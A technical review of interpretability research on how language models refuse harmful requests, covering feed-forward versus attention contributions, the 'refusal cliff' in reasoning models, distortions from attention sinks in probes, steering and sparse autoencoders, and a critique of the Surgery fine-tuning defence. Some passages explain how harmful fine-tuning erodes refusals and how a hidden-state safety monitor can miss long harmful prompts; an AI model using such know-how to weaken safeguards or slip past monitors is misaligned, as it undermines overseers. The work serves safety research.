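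By this measure, feed-forward blocks wrote more refusal than attention blocks in all 18 chat models. The feed-forward total was higher in the chat model than in its base model in all 18 pairs, while the attention total was higher in only 12. The last quarter of the layers accounted for 23% of the positive feed-forward writing in the median base model and 64% in the median chat model. Scoring intermediate states with the output layer may favour late layers, but that wouldn't explain why their share increased, since Weng and colleagues scored base and chat models the same way.

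By contrast, probes could already decode harmfulness from the base models, which had no refusal training, and chat training did not systematically improve decoding. Decoding harmfulness from a chat model therefore doesn't show that refusal depends on it.

Weng and colleagues also altered early attention updates, which changed the refusal evidence at the end of the network. Restoring the later feed-forward updates to their original values removed much more of this change than restoring the later attention updates did. This suggests that attention first brings information about harm to the end of the prompt, and later feed-forward blocks then turn it into a tendency to refuse.

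Transplanting weights gave a similar result. In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) used two pairs of models. The models in each pair had the same architecture, but only one had safety training. They copied either all the attention weights or all the feed-forward weights from the safety-trained model into the other. The table shows how many harmful prompts the resulting model refused, out of 30 that the safety-trained model refused and the other model answered.

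| Source of prompts | Qwen-based pair: attention | Qwen-based pair: feed-forward | Llama-based pair: attention | Llama-based pair: feed-forward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwinPrompt | 5 | 19 | 5 | 21 |
| SGXSTest | 2 | 17 | 0 | 4 |
| AdvBench | 10 | 27 | 0 | 17 |

Transplanting feed-forward weights recovered at least 2.7 times as many refusals as transplanting attention weights in every comparison. Feed-forward weights also outnumber attention weights, by about four to one in Llama 3.1 8B, so some of the advantage may come from replacing more of the network. The effect was not always limited to harmful prompts. In the Qwen-based pair, the feed-forward transplant also caused refusals of 11 of 30 harmless prompts, while the attention transplant caused none.

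Zong and colleagues then added feed-forward weights in groups of four layers, each time choosing the group that most increased refusals. The ninth to twelfth layers were chosen first in all six combinations of model pair and test set. These layers are much earlier than the last quarter of the network, where Weng and colleagues found most of the writing. Both results could be correct, because a change in the middle layers can alter what later blocks write. In five of the six searches, adding more groups reduced refusals at some point, so refusal also depended on how the groups interacted.

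A change to the first token's massive activations is unlikely to explain this result. Those activations first appear in earlier layers, and copying only the ninth to twelfth layers doesn't change the weights that create them.

### The refusal cliff in reasoning models

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, so the closing template of the prompt may be thousands of tokens away when the answer begins. In *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a probe on 256 examples to predict from a last-layer hidden state whether a model would refuse, then applied it to every token of the prompt and the reasoning.

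In models that often complied with harmful requests, the predicted probability of refusal rose during the reasoning and levelled off about as high as in better-aligned models. It then dropped sharply at the last few tokens, the fixed markers that end the reasoning. Yin and colleagues call this drop the refusal cliff. Models with stronger safety training, such as Phi-4-Reasoning, showed little or no cliff. Cutting the reasoning short made the cliff smaller and refusals more common.

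It is less clear that the high values before the cliff represent an intention to refuse. The probe's refusal examples came from a set of harmful requests and its other examples from ordinary conversations, so it may partly detect a harmful topic. Weng and colleagues' results support this reading. In six Qwen reasoning models, harmfulness stayed decodable throughout the reasoning, but feed-forward blocks added little refusal signal until just before the answer, when the median jumped to 16.8. With reasoning switched off, the median at the same point was 13.9. A model may therefore represent harmfulness for a long time without yet being disposed to refuse.

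Yin and colleagues looked for the cause of the cliff in the attention heads. They ran the probe on each head's contribution at the cliff separately and found a small set of heads, mostly in deeper layers, that lowered the predicted probability of refusal. Setting the outputs of these heads, about 3% of the total, to zero reduced the rate of harmful answers to below 10%. Before the change, two of the models, distilled from DeepSeek-R1, had given harmful answers to about 32% of direct harmful requests.

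These heads therefore affect the model's behaviour as well as the probe's predictions, though the size of the effect is uncertain. Yin and colleagues warn that disabling many heads can make a model's output collapse, and garbled replies also count as harmless. The probe's predicted probability of refusal also rose, which suggests that collapsed output doesn't explain the whole improvement.

The experiment doesn't establish whether these heads attend to sinks, because the tracing measures what a head adds, not which tokens it attends to. Yin and colleagues suspect that the heads respond to specific earlier content, since the closing markers are the same in every reply but the cliff appears only for harmful requests. A head that always gave nearly all its attention to an empty sink would add a small, nearly fixed vector, which would not easily explain an effect that depends on the request.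 But the heads might attend to a sink on harmless requests and to other tokens on harmful ones. Recording their attention at the closing markers on both kinds of request would show whether they do.

### Storage, constant bias and regulation

The swapping experiment by Leong and colleagues is the best evidence here that tokens store refusal information, but it locates that information at the closing template tokens. Those tokens would count as sinks only if they also attract a large share of attention regardless of their meaning. The first token cannot store information about a request, because the causal mask prevents it from attending to later tokens.

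A constant bias is much harder to detect with these methods, because most of them compare harmful prompts with harmless ones. Suppose a sink adds the same vector to the residual stream in both cases. Subtracting one average from the other removes that vector from the refusal direction. Swapping the sink's values between the two prompts changes nothing. The vector's direct contribution to refusal evidence would also largely cancel out when Weng and colleagues subtract the result for harmless prompts. All three methods could therefore miss the vector even if refusal depends on it.

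The weight transplants provide a limited test of this possibility. The attention weights include the matrices that turn the first token's state into keys and values. If safety training had built a bias into those matrices that was enough on its own to cause refusals, copying the attention weights should have restored most refusals, but it restored between none and ten out of 30. The constant may still be necessary, because the base model may already have had it, and because the transplanted attention weights might work only with the matching feed-forward weights.

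The idea that sinks play a regulating role fits the finding that attention blocks bring in the information about harm, since sinks affect how much a head takes from other tokens. It would also fit the shift of attention towards the closing template. But Leong and colleagues counted only attention to the request and the closing template, not to the first token or anything else before the request.

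Suppose a head gives the first token, which is the sink, 60% of its attention on harmless requests, the request 20% and the closing template 20%. On harmful requests the shares become 40%, 15% and 45%. Leong and colleagues' method would record the request's loss of 5 percentage points and the template's gain of 25, but not the sink's loss of 20. Repeating the analysis with the first token included would show whether the extra attention to the template comes from the sink.

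Even then, a drop in attention to the sink could accompany refusal without causing it. To test this, researchers would also have to keep the sink's share of attention at the level seen with harmless prompts and count refusals. The abstract of *LLM Jailbreaks Exploit Attention Sinks*, from a 2026 workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, reports that later sinks in some prompts weaken the refusal signal.

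## How massive activations distort probes and steering

Probes read hidden states, and steering adds a vector to them to change what the model writes. Both methods often start by averaging hidden states over several tokens or comparing their directions, so massive activations can distort the results whether or not attention sinks are involved in refusal.

### One token in the average

Suppose a prompt has 20 tokens, and the first token's hidden state has a norm (length) of 1,000 while the others have norms of 30. In the average of the 20 hidden states, the first token contributes a vector of length 1,000/20, or 50. The other 19 together contribute at most 19 × 30/20, or 28.5, when they all point the same way, and about 6.5 when their directions are unrelated. The average therefore mostly reflects the first token, which is the same for every request.

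A difference of means cancels this constant only if the prompts have equal lengths. If the harmful prompts had 25 tokens and the harmless ones 20, the first token would contribute 40 to the harmful mean and 50 to the harmless mean, so the difference would include a vector of length 10 that reflects only prompt length. With equal lengths, the constant should nearly cancel even without a BOS token. In Qwen3-4B, which has none, Shi and colleagues found that the first token's state had almost the same norm and direction for different inputs.

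Cosine similarity involves no subtraction, so the first token's constant contribution stays in both averages. For example, the other tokens in two 20-token prompts might contribute perpendicular vectors of length 28.5 to their averages. Without the first token, the similarity of the averages is 0. If the first token adds the same vector of length 50 to both averages, perpendicular to the other two vectors, the similarity is 50²/(50² + 28.5²), or 0.75. It is 0.98 if the other tokens' vectors have a length of only 6.5.

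Massive activations also affect principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most. If each token in the example is a data point and the ordinary tokens roughly cancel out, the first token's direction accounts for about 98% of the variance. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) found that the first principal component accounted for 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten models.

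Trained probes are less vulnerable, because they can learn to ignore a constant. *PoolBench* (Agarwal, 2026) compared 19 ways of reducing a passage to one vector, using probes for 17 properties, such as toxicity and academic tone, in three base models. The score was the probability that a probe ranks a passage with the property above one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. Probes on the first token scored 0.50, as expected, because the causal mask prevents that token from attending to later ones. Probes on the last token scored 0.764, and probes on the average of all tokens scored 0.770.

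However, most of Agarwal's passages had 300 to 500 tokens. In a 400-token passage, a first token with a norm of 1,000 adds only 2.5 to the average. A one-sentence harmful request is much closer in length to the 20-token example.

### The compression valley

The same imbalance affects a common measure of how much information a layer holds. Researchers stack the hidden states of a text into a matrix, one row per token, and compute its singular values σ, which measure how far the matrix extends along a set of perpendicular directions. The matrix entropy is

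*H = −(sum of p log₂ p), where each p = σ² / (sum of all σ²)*

The matrix-based entropy of a model's hidden states is zero when all the states lie along one line and rises as they spread evenly over more directions. In many models it drops sharply in the middle layers, a pattern known as the compression valley.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues measured an entropy of about 0.02 bits in the valley of Llama 3 8B. When they removed the BOS token's massive activations, the entropy stayed near 0.4 to 0.5 bits. They also proved that the largest σ² is at least the squared norm of the BOS state, so a single row with a huge norm is enough to produce a valley.

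If all the states in the 20-token example are perpendicular, the 19 ordinary tokens alone have an entropy of log₂ 19, or 4.25 bits. Adding the first token lowers the entropy to 0.19 bits, although the other 19 states haven't changed. Entropy can therefore be low because one token dominates, even when the other states have lost no information.

Measurements from unmodified models support this interpretation. When Delisle and Tan excluded the first position from their analysis of Llama 3.1 8B, the first principal component's share of the variance fell from 97% to 3%, so the other tokens' states were spread over many directions. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that their own question-answering probes were most accurate at 25% to 75% of the network's depth, inside the valley. They suggest that compression makes such information easier to read, but the entropy figures don't establish that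 the ordinary tokens were compressed.

### Which tokens to leave out

Dropping the first token is a common remedy, but it doesn't work in every model. The table shows how much of the variance the first principal component explains, as Delisle and Tan measured it on texts of up to 128 tokens.

| Model | All tokens | Without the first position | Also without special tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
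| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.6% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, no BOS token | 98.2% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% | 91.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 76.5% | 66.7% | 14.9% |

The remedy works when almost all massive activations occur at the first position. When they also occur at later tokens, researchers have to find those tokens, for example by testing how similar they are to the BOS token, as Wong and colleagues do. *Mitigating Attention Sinks and Massive Activations in Audio-Visual Speech Recognition with LLMs* (2025) reports the same similarity in speech-recognition models built on language models, from layer 2 onwards.

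The Llama rows also show that it matters whether the input includes a BOS token. TransformerLens, an interpretability library, adds one by default, even for models trained without it, because attention heads tend to use the first position as a resting state (*Coverage for transformer_lens/HookedTransformer.py*). If a researcher turns this off but still discards the first position, the analysis loses a real word and may keep most of the distortion.

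Discarding a token from an analysis is much safer than removing its massive activations while the model runs. When Delisle and Tan replaced each token's value along the first principal component with the overall average, Llama 3.1 8B's prediction loss rose from 2.60 to 4.61. Using the average for each position instead left the loss at 2.60, so in that model the component acts as a fixed signal of position. In Qwen2.5 7B, even the position averages raised the loss from 2.58 to 4.44.

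### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) approximates each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Researchers call these directions features and hope that each has a recognisable meaning, such as a topic or a tendency to refuse. They often judge an SAE by how much of the variance it explains, and massive activations can make this score misleading. If the first principal component holds a share *w* of the variance and the SAE reproduces it almost perfectly, then

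*unexplained share of the rest ≈ unexplained share of the total / (1 − w)*

When the first component holds 97% of the variance, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) that misses only 1% of the total can miss a third of the rest. Delisle and Tan's SAEs for Qwen2.5 7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the first component. The missing part could include information about harm.

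The features that seem most important can also depend on the random starting point of the SAE's training. Delisle and Tan ranked features by how much worse the model predicted text without them, then looked for matches in SAEs trained from different starting points. In the five most affected models, an average of about 44 to 48 of the top 50 features had no match, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 features chosen at random. Each SAE represented the dominant direction with a different set of features.

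SAE developers take several precautions. *Gemma Scope* (2024), a public collection of SAEs for Gemma 2, excluded activations from BOS, end-of-sequence and padding tokens. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) describes excluding BOS and padding positions in Gemma 2 2B. OpenAI's SAEs for GPT-2 normalise each token's state separately. In the 20-token example, this would reduce the first token's share of the average to one-twentieth. Dividing the whole dataset by a single number would leave the first token just as dominant.

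An SAE trained without massive activations can fail when applied to them. Delisle and Tan trained SAEs on GPT-2's hidden states, excluding the largest ones. When they replaced all the hidden states at one layer with the SAE's approximations, the model's prediction loss was 5.32, compared with 4.11 for an ordinary SAE. They instead propose removing the first principal component before the SAE processes a state and adding it back afterwards. In the affected models, this raised the share of the top 50 features that recurred between runs from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%.

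### Where to read and where to steer

Reading only the last token of the prompt avoids averaging. Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026), in *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, note that earlier work on steering often uses the last token or the one before it. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) includes last-token probes and two probes that combine tokens from a chosen set, either by averaging the tokens' scores or by learning a weight for each token. For a linear score, averaging the scores is the same as scoring the average state, so the chosen set should exclude sinks.

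A fixed position can also select the wrong token. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) adjusted the position for each model because a fixed one often captured padding or end-of-sequence tokens.

The choice of token position matters a great deal, even among sensible positions near the end of the prompt. Davarmanesh and colleagues tried to steer Llama 3.1 8B towards 512 concepts, including fears, moods and areas of expertise. For each concept, they compared prompts with and without an opening instruction to express it, and learned a direction from one of four closing template tokens. They used either the same token at every layer or, at each layer, the one that attended most strongly to the instruction. The table gives the percentage of concepts for which steering succeeded.

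| Token used to find the direction | Fears | Moods | Average over five groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-of-header marker | 74.5% | 72.5% | 61.3% |
| The word "assistant" | 9.3% | 78.8% | 26.6% |
| End-of-header marker | 10.3% | 99.0% | 49.3% |
| Line break | 12.1% | 96.9% | 39.9% |
| Chosen by attention | 72.7% | 99.0% | 78.2% |

The experiment didn't test whether massive activations cause these differences. All four tokens come after the request, so it also doesn't compare them with the BOS token. For refusal, failing to steer from one template token is weak evidence that the model has no usable direction for the concept.

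The choice of tokens also matters when steering vectors are computed from averaged activations. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) averages only over response tokens, which leaves out the start of the context. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) averages over every position in Llama 3 70B and then normalises the steering direction. Normalising sets the vector's length but can't remove a contribution from the first token.

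Massive activations can also distort the choice of steering strength. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) reports using larger steering vectors in a setting where the mean activation norm was much greater. If such a mean includes a sink, it can be a poor guide to how large the vector should be. In the 20-token example, the mean norm is 78.5, so a vector scaled to it would be 2.6 times as long as an ordinary token's state. The median norm, 30, would be a better guide.

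Adding the same vector at every position also affects some tokens much more than others. In the example, a perpendicular vector of length 30 rotates an ordinary token's state by 45 degrees but the first token's by less than 2 degrees. The first token's key therefore stays almost the same while other tokens' queries and keys change, which could shift attention towards the sink.

In *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) examined how steering changed attention in Gemma 2 2B on one prompt, "How can I make a cake?" When they steered every token, three of the eight heads in the next layer almost stopped attending to the instruction and attended mostly to the BOS token. Steering only the first two and last two tokens of the prompt disturbed attention much less. In a wider test on school-level arithmetic, steering every token cut the model's accuracy from 79% to 11%,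 while steering only those four positions cut it to 51%.

Steering could therefore change refusal partly by reducing the model's attention to the request. Arditi and colleagues' intervention at every position left most benchmark scores almost unchanged, so it probably did not severely disrupt attention in this way. Measuring attention to the sink before and after steering would show how much of a change in refusal could be due to reduced attention to the request.

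### What a safety monitor could get wrong

A monitor that compares averaged hidden states by cosine similarity could indicate that a model barely distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, or that fine-tuning or quantization had left its internal states almost intact. In the 20-token example, the similarity could be 0.98 even if the contribution of every token after the first had changed completely.

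Prompt length can also distort a monitor's score. Suppose the monitor projects the average token state onto a direction thought to represent harm, and this direction has a cosine similarity of 0.02 with the first token's state. The first token then adds 1.0 to the score of a 20-token prompt but only 0.1 to that of a 200-token prompt. The monitor could miss a long harmful request if its threshold was set on short prompts.

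Other findings about refusal are much less vulnerable to these errors. Arditi and colleagues took their refusal direction from individual template tokens after the request, so their averages never included the first token's state. If a probe separates new harmful and harmless prompts of matching length, a constant first token can't explain its success. Leong and colleagues' results from swapping values at the closing template are even less vulnerable, because the swaps changed the model's replies.

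## Fine-tuning: sink patterns and the loss of refusal

Companies that sell access to a chat model often let customers fine-tune it, which means training it further on their own examples. If even a small share of those examples answer harmful requests, the model refuses less often. Researchers can check whether sinks matter for refusal by comparing a model's attention before and after this kind of fine-tuning.

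Liu and colleagues made this comparison and used it to build a defence called Surgery, which penalises certain sink patterns during fine-tuning. Surgery clearly reduces harmful answers. There is much weaker evidence for their explanation, which is that the heads that learn harmful behaviour can be recognised by their attention to the sink.

### How the penalty works

Surgery first picks one sink token in each text. It adds up the attention that each token receives from all the others, over all heads, and takes the token with the highest total. This is usually the first token. A head's sink value is the average attention that the other tokens give it. If the sink comes first in a text of *T* tokens,

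*sink value = (sum of attention to the sink from tokens 2 to T) / (T − 1)*

Liu and colleagues compute this on two sets of texts. Both contain harmful requests, but the replies comply in one set and refuse in the other. The model reads these replies from a dataset and doesn't write them itself. For each head,

*sink divergence = sink value on harmful answers − sink value on refusals*

In Llama 3 8B Instruct, which has 1,024 heads, about half had a positive divergence and half a negative one. Surgery penalises only the positive values:

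*total loss = ordinary training loss + λ × (average over heads of max(0, sink divergence))*

For example, if four heads have divergences of 0.04, 0.01, −0.02 and −0.05, the negative values count as zero and the average is 0.05/4, or 0.0125. With λ at 300, the value Liu and colleagues normally use, the penalty adds 3.75 to the loss. That is more than Llama 3.1 8B's usual loss on ordinary text, so even small divergences add a large penalty.

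Each training step uses a batch of the customer's data for the ordinary loss. The company supplies two more batches for the penalty, one of harmful answers and one of refusals. Because the penalty depends only on attention weights, it never directly trains the model to write the refusals.

### How well the defence works

In the main experiment, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct on 1,000 examples, 10% of them harmful and the rest school-level word problems from GSM8K. They then gave the model 1,000 new harmful requests. The harmful score is the percentage of replies that a classifier judged unsafe.

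| Model | Harmful score, no defence | Harmful score, Surgery | GSM8K accuracy, no defence | GSM8K accuracy, Surgery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 27.6 | 8.9 | 64.7% | 68.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 27.3 | 8.2 | 77.0% | 77.1% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 27.3 | 11.3 | 90.7% | 89.7% |

Surgery had a lower harmful score than the six other defences in all three models. The margin was large in Llama and Qwen, where the next best scores were 14.8 and 17.2. It was small in Gemma, where the runner-up scored 9.5 and solved more of the word problems (80.4%). Surgery also worked on two other sets of harmful requests and when the customer's task was classifying film reviews or news. When the share of harmful examples rose from 5% to 20%, its harmful score rose only from 8.8 to 9.3.

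The defence is sensitive to its settings. At ten times the normal learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights, the Llama model's harmful score was 23.3 and its GSM8K accuracy was 6.2%. Accuracy was similarly low at that rate without a defence. A competing method called AsFT, which restricts the direction of weight changes, kept accuracy at 71.7% with a harmful score of 19.3. Huang, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2025) had already found in *Antidote* that a high learning rate or many passes through the data can defeat existing defences.

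At a tenth of the normal rate, Surgery's harmful score was only 1.5, but the model solved 19.4% of the problems, compared with 47.7% without a defence. Too large a penalty can also make results worse. Raising λ from 300 to 500 made little difference in Llama, but in Qwen it roughly doubled the harmful score, to 22.2, and reduced accuracy to 86.7%.

One result doesn't fit well with the idea that Surgery works by stopping heads from learning harmful behaviour. When the customer's data contained no harmful examples, the Llama model's harmful score was 15.1 without a defence and 5.5 with Surgery. This 9.6-point reduction is about half the 18.7-point reduction in the main experiment, so the penalty must also preserve or strengthen refusal in some other way. It might make the model more cautious in general, but Liu and colleagues measured harmless behaviour only on the customer's tasks, so one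 can't tell from their results whether the model also refuses more harmless requests.

### Do heads with positive divergence cause harm?

Liu and colleagues give two main reasons for thinking that heads with positive divergence are responsible. The first is that the number of these heads rises with the share of harmful training data. In their example, which uses a competing defence called Lisa, it rose from 553 (54% of all heads) with no harmful data to 580 (57%) when half the data was harmful.

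A change of 27 heads is small, and more than half of the heads were already positive before any harmful data was added to the training. Positive divergence alone therefore does not make a head harmful. The two trends could also share a cause, since training on harmful answers changes both what a model writes and how it attends to such answers when it reads them.

The second reason comes from disabling heads after fine-tuning by setting their outputs to zero. The paper contradicts itself about the results. It reports that disabling more heads with positive divergence increased harmfulness and that disabling heads with negative divergence reduced it. In the next sentence, it concludes that the positive heads are the harmful ones, although that result would imply the opposite.

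The contradictory sentence is probably a slip. Both the experiment's figure caption and the paper's later summary of its evidence describe disabling positive heads as suppressing harmfulness. Liu and colleagues' abstract for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML also associates positive divergence with harmfulness, although it doesn't mention disabling heads.

Even if the caption is right, a lower harmful score after disabling heads is hard to interpret, because nonsense replies usually count as safe. A higher harmful score after disabling negative heads would be more informative, because nonsense replies can't explain an increase. But those heads might matter more for refusal only because of the layers they are in. Disabling equal numbers of randomly chosen heads in the same layers, and checking that the replies still make sense, would settle both points.

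### Long answers and short refusals

Sink divergence has a more basic problem, which is that it can differ from zero only because harmful answers are longer than refusals. Imagine a head in which each of 50 prompt tokens gives the sink 0.5 of its attention and each reply token gives it 0.8, whatever the reply contains. A refusal of 20 tokens has a sink value of

*(50 × 0.5 + 20 × 0.8) / 70 = 0.59*

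and a harmful answer of 200 tokens has a sink value of

*(50 × 0.5 + 200 × 0.8) / 250 = 0.74*

The sink divergence is 0.15, although reply tokens attend to the sink in the same way in both texts. The divergence comes only from the longer answer, which gives the reply tokens more weight in the average.

The same lengths can also produce a negative divergence. If the reply tokens give the sink 0.3 instead of 0.8, the sink values are 0.44 for the refusal and 0.34 for the harmful answer, so the divergence is −0.10. In general, if prompt tokens give the sink *a* and reply tokens give it *b*,

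*sink divergence = (b − a) × (reply's share of the harmful text − reply's share of the refusal text)*

With these lengths, the second factor is 0.8 − 0.29, or 0.51, for every head. The sign then depends only on whether the head attends to the sink more in replies than in prompts, so heads would fall into a positive and a negative group even if none responded to harm.

Real heads are less uniform, but text length does affect this kind of measurement. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* reports that its count of sink heads tends to fall as texts get longer, and recommends comparing only texts of equal length. This effect is the opposite of the one in the first example, but it is still a confound. It can arise when a head spreads its attention evenly. The token at position 10 then gives the first token a tenth of its attention and the token at position 100 gives it a hundredth,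 so the sink value falls from 0.06 over 70 tokens to 0.02 over 250.

Liu and colleagues do not describe matching the two kinds of reply for length, and their sample outputs suggest that the difference is large. When asked how to tie someone's shoelaces together unnoticed, the undefended model wrote well over 100 words, while the model with Surgery refused in one 14-word sentence.

If the two sets share the same prompts, a partial remedy is to average over only the reply tokens. The causal mask makes every prompt token attend in exactly the same way in both texts, so only the reply tokens can differ. Researchers would also have to cut both replies to the same length, for example the first 15 tokens, because attention to the sink can change with position. The published algorithm samples harmful answers and refusals in separate steps and isn't described as using the same prompts for both, so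 differences between requests could also add to the divergence.

Matching the prompts would also clarify what sink divergence measures. Attention at the closing template, where much of the refusal information is found, would be identical in the two texts. Any remaining divergence would reflect how a head processes a refusal or harmful answer already in the text, which may be related to how the model chooses between them but is not the same process.

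Measuring attention to only one sink token causes a smaller problem. Liu and colleagues found two sink tokens in Gemma 2 9B. If a head's attention shifted from the measured token to the other, its sink value would fall even though it attended to sinks as much as before.

### Whether the defence depends on sinks

None of these problems affects the harmful scores, because Liu and colleagues measured those on the models' own replies. A penalty can work as a defence even if the theory behind it is wrong. *Panacea* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that adding random changes to a fine-tuned model's weights can restore its safe behaviour, even though such changes aren't based on any theory of where harmful behaviour is. The model then performs worse on the customer's task.

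After training with Surgery, more than 96% of heads had negative divergence, which confirms that the penalty changed divergence as intended. This doesn't explain why the harmful score was lower, because the same weight updates could have changed much else in the model.

One experiment by Liu and colleagues comes close to a control. They replaced sink divergence with the difference in the size of a head's output between harmful answers and refusals, and penalised positive values as before. At its best setting for each model, this penalty gave a harmful score of 9.4 in Llama and 11.6 in Gemma, compared with 8.9 and 8.2 for Surgery. GSM8K accuracy was slightly higher than Surgery's in Llama (69.3%) and clearly higher in Gemma (81.0%).

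The two measures put 508 heads in different groups, about as many as expected if the measures were unrelated. So a penalty that groups half the heads differently from Surgery protects Llama almost as well. This counts against the hypothesis that the sign of sink divergence identifies the heads that learn harm.

It is also puzzling that both penalties reduced harmful replies, since they should affect heads in opposite ways. If attending to a sink switches a head off, a head that attends to it less will usually have a larger output. Surgery reduces attention to the sink on harmful answers relative to refusals, which should make heads more active on harmful answers. The alternative penalty pushes heads to be less active on them. The benefit may therefore come from making the model process harmful answers and refusals differently, regardless of the direction of the difference.

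Several controls could separate these explanations:

- **Reverse the sign.** Researchers could penalise heads that attend to the sink more on refusals. If this protected the model equally well, the direction that Liu and colleagues consider harmful would not matter.
- **Remove the harm.** The penalty could compare long and short answers to harmless questions. A similar reduction in harmful replies would point to length or to a general effect of the penalty.
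- **Choose another token.** Penalising differences in attention to an ordinary word in the prompt would test whether the sink is special.
- **Restore the old attention.** In a model that harmful fine-tuning has already damaged, researchers could reset each head's attention to the sink to its earlier level and rescale the rest. If refusals returned, the change in sink attention would be a cause of their loss.

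Restoring attention to the sink would be the most direct test of whether it regulates refusal, because this leaves the fine-tuned weights unchanged. A positive result would not show that the sink stores information about harm. When the sink is a BOS token, it cannot store information about whether a prompt is harmful, because the causal mask prevents it from attending to later tokens.

Another possible explanation is that safety training mainly affects the opening words of a reply, so a few harmful examples may be enough to change them. A defence that constrains those words reduced the Llama model's harmful score from 27.6 to 17.6 in the same comparison. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) proposes a related defence that constrains "safety tokens", the tokens whose probabilities differ most between the aligned model and its base model. Fine-tuning may instead weaken the late feed-forward blocks,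 which Weng and colleagues found write most of the refusal signal. Measuring how much these blocks contribute to the signal before and after harmful fine-tuning would show how much of the loss happens there.

Fine-tuning may damage refusal in more than one place. *Safety Anchor*, another ICML 2026 paper, argues that defences which restrict a model's internal workings can fail because large models have spare pathways, so fine-tuning can bypass the restricted ones. If so, a penalty on sink attention could block one route to harmful behaviour, but that route may not be the usual one.

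### What ordinary fine-tuning does to sinks

Most fine-tuning seems to leave sinks and massive activations largely in place. Chat training barely changed the share of sink heads in the Llama models, though it lowered it somewhat in Mistral 7B. *Roles of Scaling and Instruction Tuning in Language Perception* (2023), which compared attention patterns across models, similarly found that instruction tuning noticeably changed overall attention only in Vicuna 13B, whereas going from 7 to 13 billion parameters changed it a great deal.

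Massive activations can survive even larger changes. *See What You Are Told* (2025) examined LLaVA-1.5 7B, a model that answers questions about images. Its developers took a version of Llama 2 7B that others had fine-tuned for conversation and trained it further on images and text. The massive activations were still in coordinates 1415 and 2533. Their location is therefore a poor indicator of how later training has changed a model, including whether the model has lost its refusals.

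Many developers use low-rank tuning (LoRA), which freezes a weight matrix *W* and learns a small correction:

*new matrix = W + BA*

If *W* has 4,096 rows and columns and the rank is 8, *B* and *A* together have 65,536 numbers, compared with almost 17 million in *W*. Developers often apply this method only to the attention matrices, while massive activations originate in the feed-forward blocks.

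Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, studied the individual weights behind these activations in the OLMo models. Across 1,000 texts, the same nine weights always produced the largest activation spikes in OLMo 1B. Setting a few of these "super weights" to zero multiplied the model's perplexity by 3,663. Low-rank tuning of the attention matrices left the super weights untouched, yet raised accuracy on a set of science questions from 61% to about 67%. A model can therefore learn a new task without changing the weights that create its massive activations.

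Training only the largest weights reduced accuracy to about 25%, the level of random guessing, however many of them the researchers trained. Training 4,096 random weights in the same feed-forward matrices raised accuracy to 64%. Harmful fine-tuning, by contrast, can remove many refusals from a model that still solves most of its arithmetic problems. This selective loss probably does not come mainly from changes to the largest weights, since training those alone reduced accuracy to chance.

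These results don't rule out a change in how much attention the sink receives. Low-rank tuning of the attention matrices changes later tokens' queries, so they can attend to the sink more or less even if the sink's own state hardly changes. Researchers could study this by fine-tuning a model on harmful data while changing only the query matrices. With a BOS token in first position, that token's keys, values and massive activations would stay exactly the same, so any loss of refusal would have to come from changes in where other tokens attend.

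Outliers can also influence what low-rank tuning learns when developers apply it to the feed-forward blocks. If *x* is the input to a matrix and *g* is the gradient at its output, the gradients are

*for W in full fine-tuning: gxᵀ*

*for B in low-rank tuning: g(Ax)ᵀ*

In full fine-tuning, a huge value in one coordinate of *x* affects only the gradient of the matching column of *W*, but in low-rank tuning, *A* first mixes all the coordinates, so the same value can dominate the whole gradient of *B*. *GraLoRA* (2025) reports this distortion and finds that it gets worse at higher ranks. Its clearest example involves channels 198 and 2427 in an early layer. Those numbers match the two units that produce massive activations in 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 models.

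Low-rank and full fine-tuning on the same harmful data might therefore damage refusal to different degrees, partly because of outliers. This remains a conjecture, because *GraLoRA* studies accuracy on ordinary tasks rather than refusal. Sink-related penalties also have uses outside safety. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) adds one during low-rank tuning to balance how much the model uses each attention head, aiming to improve reasoning and the handling of long texts.

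### Whether refusal comes to depend on the sink

Training can give sinks a larger role than they normally have. Shang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Forgetting to Forget* that training can tie the return of "unlearned" knowledge to the positions where sinks occur. Activity at these positions can therefore control whether a model shows something it has learned, at least when someone trains it for that purpose. Ordinary safety training has no such aim, so this finding doesn't establish whether it creates a similar dependence.

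The best available evidence is Shi and colleagues' experiment on a safety-tuned Qwen3-4B. When they zeroed all of the first token's input to attention, rather than 70% of it, from layer 7 onwards, the model complied with 3.0% of the harmful requests in SORRY-Bench, compared with 3.2% before. Its score on XSTest, which tests for needless refusals, rose from 66 to 80. On these figures, the model didn't need the first token's content in those layers to refuse harmful requests.

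Nonsense replies could explain part of this result too. In a version of the model that Shi and colleagues fine-tuned to follow instructions, zeroing everything cut accuracy on a general knowledge test from 54% to 28%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The results at 70% are more trustworthy, because general knowledge was unaffected and compliance with harmful requests didn't rise.

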